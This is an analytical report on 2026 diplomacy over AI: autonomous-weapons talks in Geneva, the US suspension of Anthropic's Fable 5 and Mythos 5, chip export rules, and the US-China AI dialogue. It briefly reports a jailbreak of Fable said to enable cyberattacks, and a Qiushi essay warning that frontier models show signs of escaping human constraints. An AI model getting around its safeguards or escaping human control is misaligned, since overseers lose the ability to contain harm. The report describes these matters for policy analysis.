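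Russia rejects terms that others want to put into a treaty. It calls "meaningful human control" a political phrase unrelated to law, and makes the same objection to requirements that a weapon be predictable, traceable and explainable. Palayer and Bruun report that in 2024 most states in the expert group, with Russia the most notable exception, agreed in principle on one prohibition, covering weapons whose effects nobody can reasonably anticipate or control.

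Part of the Russian argument is worth taking seriously, because tired or frightened soldiers make mistakes, and a machine that identifies tanks more accurately than they do could spare civilians. But Russia also lists an operator's moral and religious attitudes among the causes of harm that AI could reduce. A weapon without such attitudes might commit fewer war crimes, since hatred of an enemy leads to some of them, but it would also carry out unlawful orders that some soldiers would refuse on grounds of conscience.

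China considers autonomous weapons acceptable if they are under human control. This position could have similar results to Russia's, although it sounds stricter, because both governments would accept a weapon that a person can suspend at any time. China has avoided saying how much a person must know or decide before an attack.

### How they voted at the UN

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and Russia has opposed every resolution. In 2024 only Belarus and North Korea joined it in voting against. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 161 states in favour, including the United States. In 2025, under Trump, the United States voted against, as did Israel, and the result was 156 to 5.

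On 29 October 2026 the committee went further and called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with the same five states opposed and 9 abstaining, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that China abstained, as it had on the first resolution in 2023.

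Abstaining lets China avoid contradicting its declared support for a ban without committing itself to negotiations in which most states want a much broader definition than its own. This explanation is an inference, but it fits both votes.

The split was wider on military AI in general, which includes systems that analyse intelligence or propose targets. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it, while China and the United States supported it. Russia gave its reasons in a later submission, saying that it wants the expert group to remain the main forum and regards the "responsible" use of AI as a Western concept based on criteria unknown to international law.

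In 2025 Russia and the United States both opposed a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Nuclear powers generally resist outside scrutiny of their command systems, so a government may oppose such a text without wanting a machine to decide on a launch. Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

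### The end of the expert group's mandate

The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's members can add a protocol for each type of weapon, which binds only the states that accept it. They last added one in 2003. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

The group has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2023 states gave it three years to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that was a compromise between states that wanted a treaty and states that did not. Russia and Türkiye argued that states should first agree on a definition, which was likely to delay the other work because they had already discussed the subject for more than a decade without agreeing on one. By March 2026 the group's draft called for "context appropriate human judgment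 and control", ThePrint reported. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, already expected states to miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. 日本時事新聞 summarises the main measures. States should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, duration, area and scale, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much, and responsibility remains with people.

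Much of this is also on Russia's own list from the previous year. Russia therefore objected less to the precautions than to any duty to take them. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the group had confirmed general principles without agreeing on prohibitions. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but is not in the final text.

### The review conference of November 2026

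The Convention's review conference, held about every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. It had to decide what the expert group would do next, and the competing proposals differed on what the group should produce and how quickly. Finding a country to preside over the conference had apparently been difficult, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. Switzerland eventually took the role.

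| Mandate | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peruvian committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

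The American government argued that states could adopt a non-binding document immediately, without ratification, and revise it as technology changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Its position was close to Russia's, except that the United States was willing to write guidelines.

Russia spent the first day on procedure, objecting to the established practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Diplomats had predicted this in Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). The objection stalled the talks, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and the conference never adopted its agenda or its rules of procedure. Russia had an argument, since EU members are parties to the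 Convention and can speak for themselves. But it had criticised Western conferences on military AI for leaving others out, and it now wanted fewer participants to speak in the forum it preferred.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the closed-door bargaining over the text. A clear majority backed the Peruvian proposal for a protocol by 2028. On Thursday evening all its main parts were still in dispute, and during Friday night supporters gave up one point after another. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and its head of delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced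 "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he bases some of his account on what delegates told him. The adopted text still supports his main point, because it lets states "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but gives them no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group is to recommend by 2028 whether states should adopt that instrument as a binding protocol.

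China's role is harder to establish. Løvold says Russia and the United States weakened the text and does not mention China. China accepted the result, as every party had to, and its abstention in October had already shown that it would not lead the campaign for negotiations. This was at least a missed opportunity for a state that says it wants a ban.

Descriptions of the outcome differed widely. The Russian news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) reported in its headline that countries had agreed to draw up an accord to regulate autonomous weapons within two years. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the outcome a "significant achievement" but concedes that the glass could also be half empty. The new mandate goes beyond the old one because the group must now write an instrument, not just its elements.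 But the decision on the instrument's legal force will again require consensus, so Russia will have the same veto in 2028.

### Whether they block limits while warning of an arms race

Both governments have warned against military competition. In a position paper of December 2021, China urged countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. In May 2026 the two presidents praised the New START nuclear treaty for helping to prevent arms races. Campaigners reply that states worried about an arms race should accept limits on their own weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and about a dozen against.

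The criticism of Russia is fair. Russia calls for a binding treaty on outer space, where the United States is ahead, but considers existing law sufficient for autonomous weapons, which its army has reason to want in Ukraine. Strategic interest explains this difference better than any legal principle does, although the same could be said of the American position.

China has not voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons and says it supports a ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned so narrowly that nearly every useful one would be exempt. It also attended the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul but declined to join the 63 countries that adopted a list of voluntary actions there. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

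Russia replies that only a forum with the main military powers can produce rules that matter, and that consensus protects legitimate defence as well as civilians. This argument has some merit, because a protocol without Russia, China and the United States would bind mostly states that are not the leading developers of such weapons. 日本時事新聞 makes the same point on behalf of Japan, which would have to obey rules that its armed neighbours could ignore. But consensus also lets a power that wants no rules stop others from making any, and Russia has used it that way.

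Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty must now seek one outside the Convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, and most countries joined their treaty, though Russia, China and the United States did not. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from it because they fear a Russian attack. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty from the start.

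## June to December 2026: new American restrictions and the US-China talks on AI

On 2 June 2026, thirteen days after Putin and Xi signed their statement, Trump signed an executive order that gives his government a way to examine the most capable American models before their release. Ten days later the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two models already on sale. A new rule limiting Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres took effect in November, on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. By then American and Chinese officials had begun the talks on AI that the two presidents had agreed to in May, and Russia took no part in them.

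### Early government access to models

Trump's order, published in the *Federal Register* as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), deals mostly with cybersecurity. It directs federal agencies to strengthen their networks and to form a clearing house with the AI industry for finding and repairing software flaws. The important part for other countries is a new category, the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems.

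A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and Trump states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack.

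The order does not restrict foreign users, but it gives Washington some influence over which foreign companies and governments can use the strongest models early, because officials help to choose the first partners. Trump also repeats the aim of "our global AI dominance". Russia and China had objected to this kind of aim two weeks earlier.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the American company Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models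 stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

Americans and customers in allied countries lost official access, but users in Russia and mainland China had none to begin with because Anthropic does not sell its models there.

In the letter, the department cited national security but gave no details. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser at the White House, publicly explained the government's reasons. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that made a "cyber weapon" possible. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

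Anthropic gave a much less dramatic account, saying the method essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new.

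China does not seem to have been the immediate reason for the order. *All the news about Anthropic's new AI fight with the White House* (2026) notes that Sacks did not mention China in his post, and that an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Semafor the government had not raised it. A domestic quarrel may have mattered more. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who had earlier expelled Anthropic from the Pentagon, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

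### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require one company to obtain a licence immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its text. Officials relied on a regulation against military-intelligence uses by listed countries, including Russia and China. They also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the chip rules, that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

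The regulation was a strange choice because the department did not name any military-intelligence use of the models and applied a provision about a few adversaries to every foreigner.

The harder legal problem is whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting anything. Rozenshtein considers what exactly the government could have been controlling:

- **The weights**, the trained numbers that make up a model, are the clearest case. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees.
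- **Individual answers** might count if they contained information needed to build something already under control, such as software for cyberattacks. This would not by itself justify cutting off users who ask for help with a spreadsheet.
- **Remote use** of American software has not traditionally counted as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, to change that.

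The essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that in 2016 the department wrote that "potential access" to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Officials could answer that access to a model can be as good as a copy because of distillation, in which a competitor sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The essay counters that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat handing over that version as a release.

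Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. A week later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it "no longer required" a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was back online by 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

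OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to limit the release of a new model without being ordered to. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The company said this should not become the long-term default. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that the government had asked for the limit.

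### How the June order compares with the accusation of May

Rozenshtein calls this the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The Russian-Chinese accusation fitted the June restriction better than the chip controls, which withheld hardware rather than AI itself. For 18 days, a government decision kept everyone outside the United States from using two models. It took effect within hours because the models ran on American servers, an example of Farrell and Newman's "chokepoint effect" at the top of the supply chain.

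The purpose fits much less well, because a government that wanted to keep its country dominant would hardly take the leading product away from its allies and its own citizens. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected the order to help open-weight models, including those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, and RANE thought it could be a victory for Chinese rivals. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry.

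A foreign ministry deciding which model to build on had less reason to care about Washington's motive. It had now seen that Washington could remove a model by sending one letter based on disputed facts, and that being an ally made no difference. This is a better argument for technological sovereignty than any in Putin and Xi's statement.

Chinese officials said surprisingly little about the order. On 17 June, five days after it was issued, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, told an American business audience that AI must not lead to a new "iron curtain" or an "AI version of Star Wars". According to a summary by the Chinese news site TMTPost, he also praised the planned dialogue between the two governments. The summary does not mention Anthropic. Chinese academics did discuss the order. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*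 (2026) examined it alongside a policy essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published the day before.

The order of 12 June is more strikingly absent from a long article that People's Daily Online (2026) published on 25 June, while the ban was still in force. The article accuses the United States of using trade and technology "as a weapon and a tool" and warns against "digital hegemony". Its examples include a paid influencer campaign against Chinese AI, a bill to restrict research cooperation, and Anthropic's complaints that Chinese companies had obtained its data illegally, but the order would have been a better example than any of these. Perhaps the editors did not think China was harmed by losing models that its citizens could not officially use. Beijing may also have been protecting its dialogue with Washington, which the article warmly supports.

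Russian officials do not appear to have commented on the order either, although Putin had been warning since 2023 against dependence on foreign models.

### Distillation and an unpublished framework

In July senior American officials called for investigations of Chinese companies over the distillation of American models and suggested possible sanctions for intellectual property theft. China's commerce ministry answered on 27 July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that the threats were a typical form of "AI hegemony". Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) also quotes the ministry's objection to the American practice of "politicizing and instrumentalizing".

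The ministry repeated the May accusation, but this time it named the United States, which Putin and Xi had avoided doing in their paragraph on AI, and stretched the word "hegemony" to cover a complaint about copying. A company may reasonably object when a competitor trains on its product's answers, whichever country dominates the market. But sanctions that cut a Chinese developer off from American suppliers would go far beyond remedying that.

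The framework that Trump had ordered in June came in early August, but the administration did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it covers closed models and explicitly exempts open models once their developers have released them. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi therefore fall outside it. Officials had considered other measures against Chinese models, including use of the Entity List and an order making American companies that host them liable for security breaches. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed oligopoly at home more than Chinese competition.

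Think tanks that seldom agree described the framework in similar terms. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) had already called it "a licensing system in disguise" in July, because companies that declined the tests could expect retaliation. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an allied government would need American consent to test a system that its hospitals were about to adopt. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information.

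### China's replies to the call for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because he feared that people would lose control of the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Moscow Times. Trump defended his light regulation and called those who raised the issue "negative forces".

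Beijing's first answer also sounded dismissive. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 September that threat narratives, confrontation and unfair competition could only obstruct the governance of AI and served nobody's interests, Xinhua reports. Guo took the danger more seriously when a journalist raised the subject again the next day. He said that the faster AI advanced, the more important it was to strengthen safety measures in time and keep the technology under control. He pointed out that Chinese agencies had just published version 3.0 of their framework for AI safety, with revised categories of risk. According to Xinhua, he also said that no country or company could find a solution alone and that the UN should remain the main channel.

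Guo does not say in either report whether Chinese companies should slow down. His suspicion is understandable, because a general slowdown would keep the leading companies ahead, and Amodei has argued for years for strict limits on chip sales to China. But if only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones could catch up, so Beijing could also have welcomed the proposal and done nothing. Guo instead talked about loss of control, which suggests that the government was already worried about it.

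### Zhang's article and Xi's visit to Washington

On 17 September, two days after Guo's second answer, China's ambassador to Russia, Zhang Hanhui, published an article in the Russian weekly *Argumenty i Fakty*. According to the newspaper's summary, Zhang argued that the United States politicises AI, uses it as an instrument of policy and forces other countries to choose its technology, while China regards AI as the property of all humanity. In a July article in *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, he had described the founding of WAICO as the moment when China's ideas on responsible AI became an international mechanism. Xinhua reprinted the July article under a headline about the "united position" of China and Russia.

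The first half of the charge repeats the May statement for a Russian audience. The second half adds a more specific claim, that buyers are being forced, which the May text did not make. "Forces" is too strong a word for the American programme to export AI packages, since buyers can decline them. It is more accurate for the May 2025 warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips.

The tone changed a week later, when Xi began a three-day visit to the United States. On the day he arrived, according to TMTPost, Xie wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the two countries should compete over who innovates and governs AI better, without a "silicon curtain". Officials held the first session of the AI dialogue around the time of the visit. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted these talks with Trump's public rejection of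 limits on AI. The presidents themselves disagreed on 24 September, when Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. If an AI agent run by a company in one country broke into computers in the other, for example, officials could use the channel to explain quickly that it was not a state attack. The channel was probably among the first results because it requires no agreement about chips or leadership.

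This was still more than the May meeting had produced. A few days before the visit, Stan noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything in Beijing and that the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not shipping.

The American account of the visit used the term "superintelligence" where the Chinese one referred to artificial intelligence. Asked about this on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China respected the American choice of words, Xinhua reports. China conceded little by saying so at the time, but the difference in terms mattered more in November.

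Xie described the results to *Newsweek* at the end of the month. In *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), a copy of a *Washington Examiner* report on the interview, he called AI a "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation" and wanted the two countries to install "guardrails and brakes" together. He expected the next round of the dialogue in November.

### Wang Yi's remarks and the Qiushi essay

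On 23 October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors, the financier John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States had the ability and the duty to develop and govern AI together. He said AI should always remain under human control. Xinhua reports that he also wanted the two countries to discuss rules and standards "applicable throughout the world".

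That last wish is hard to reconcile with earlier Chinese policy. At the UN, China's ambassador had condemned "small circles" that write rules for everyone else, and the US-China talks involve only two countries. Wang can reply that discussing a rule is different from imposing it, and that a global standard would be worth little without the two leading AI powers.

In November *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

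Editors of party journals do not print such claims casually, although an essay in one is not a government decision. In May the two presidents had named no risks from AI. Someone who expects AI to escape control would also think China needs to talk to the countries that build frontier models, and Russia's own developers estimate that it is about a year behind the best of those.

### The rule of 19 November on foreign data centres

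Chinese companies could still legally rent American chips in foreign data centres until the Commerce Department restricted this on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), explains that a licence is now necessary for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This avoids the legal weakness of the June order. Officials attached the requirement to the chip, which the owner of the data centre has to import, so they did not have to argue that remote use is an export.

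The restrictions could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. Data centre owners in third countries also have to choose between Chinese customers and an uncomplicated supply of American chips. Zhang had complained about this kind of pressure on others two months earlier.

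The damage to Russia would be indirect. Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad may buy more Huawei chips instead, leaving fewer for Sberbank.

Neither Beijing nor Moscow seems to have made the rule a major issue in public, and Xi met Trump on the day it took effect. More restrictions may follow. On 3 December, The Washington Sun reported that Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill and that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval.

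### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for the third time in 2026. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports tariff reductions on roughly $60 billion of trade and an agreement to maintain the trade truce that was due to expire in January. On AI, there are several accounts of what the presidents agreed:

| Source of the account | What the two presidents agreed on AI |
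|---|---|
| Trump | Some joint or "minimum" guardrails, without details |
| Scott Bessent, US treasury secretary | Humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI |
| Chinese government | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |

The Chinese wording comes from Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), a column from early December. The wording repeats what Xi said in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September, and does not refer specifically to weapons.

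Bessent said on American television the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip. But neither government put it into a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither side has explained how human control would work, Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

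The American wording also leaves unclear which weapons the promise covers. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bessent speaking of military decisions made by "SI", short for superintelligence. Trump discussed superintelligence with Xi but did not define it. If the administration uses the term as a new name for AI, the promise covers every drone that selects its own target, but if it means machines far more intelligent than people, no existing weapon is covered.

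American conduct that week supports the narrower reading. According to Løvold, American and Russian diplomats in Geneva were removing prohibitions from a text on autonomous weapons on the night after Bessent spoke. If the United States had just accepted human involvement in all military decisions, it could have left some of those prohibitions in place.

According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump also rejected global regulation of AI at the time of the summit. His science adviser had done the same at the Security Council in 2025. This position is compatible with guardrails if Trump wants an understanding with China but no international regulator. Xi wants both an understanding with the United States and an international regulator, and he has his own international organisation that needs members.

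### The common position with Russia

Chinese officials and state media kept using the language of May, but not with everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker and audience | Message about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Xie Feng, American business | No new "iron curtain"; use the dialogue |
| 25 June | People's Daily Online, foreign readers | Uses technology "as a weapon and a tool" |
| 27 July | Commerce ministry, the press | Threatens sanctions, a form of "AI hegemony" |
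| 17 September | Zhang Hanhui, Russian readers | Turns AI into an instrument of policy |
| 23 September | Xie Feng, Chinese readers | Should compete without a "silicon curtain" |
| 23 October | Wang Yi, American visitors | Can and must govern AI together with China |

The accusations came before Xi's trip to Washington, and the friendlier messages mostly went to Americans, so either timing or audience could explain the pattern. Six statements are too few to separate the two explanations. They do show that China had not dropped the accusation and was willing to name the United States when it spoke alone. China still did not let the accusation prevent talks.

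Russia is not a party to the dialogue or the incident channel. On 1 October, Sputnik's Chinese service relayed Xie's *Newsweek* interview without Russian comment. It reported his warning about AI's risks and the Chinese foreign ministry's readiness to keep talking to Washington. The Kremlin and the Russian foreign ministry do not appear to have taken a public position on the talks.

Moscow had reasons to keep quiet. It could hardly object to talks about preventing accidents, and criticism would have annoyed China, the supplier on which Russia's AI industry increasingly depends. The May statement does not forbid either country to negotiate with Washington. The two governments had promised to coordinate their positions in international organisations, which does not cover a conversation between Trump and Xi.

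The talks still work against Russia's aim of being one of the powers in a multipolar world, because Wang was proposing that two countries discuss standards for all the others. Russia might see those standards only once China brought them to the UN or to WAICO. Russia and China could also move further apart on military AI. Russia rejects "meaningful human control" as a political phrase, so if China promised the United States in writing that people will always take part in military decisions, it would be committing to more than Russia has been willing to accept.
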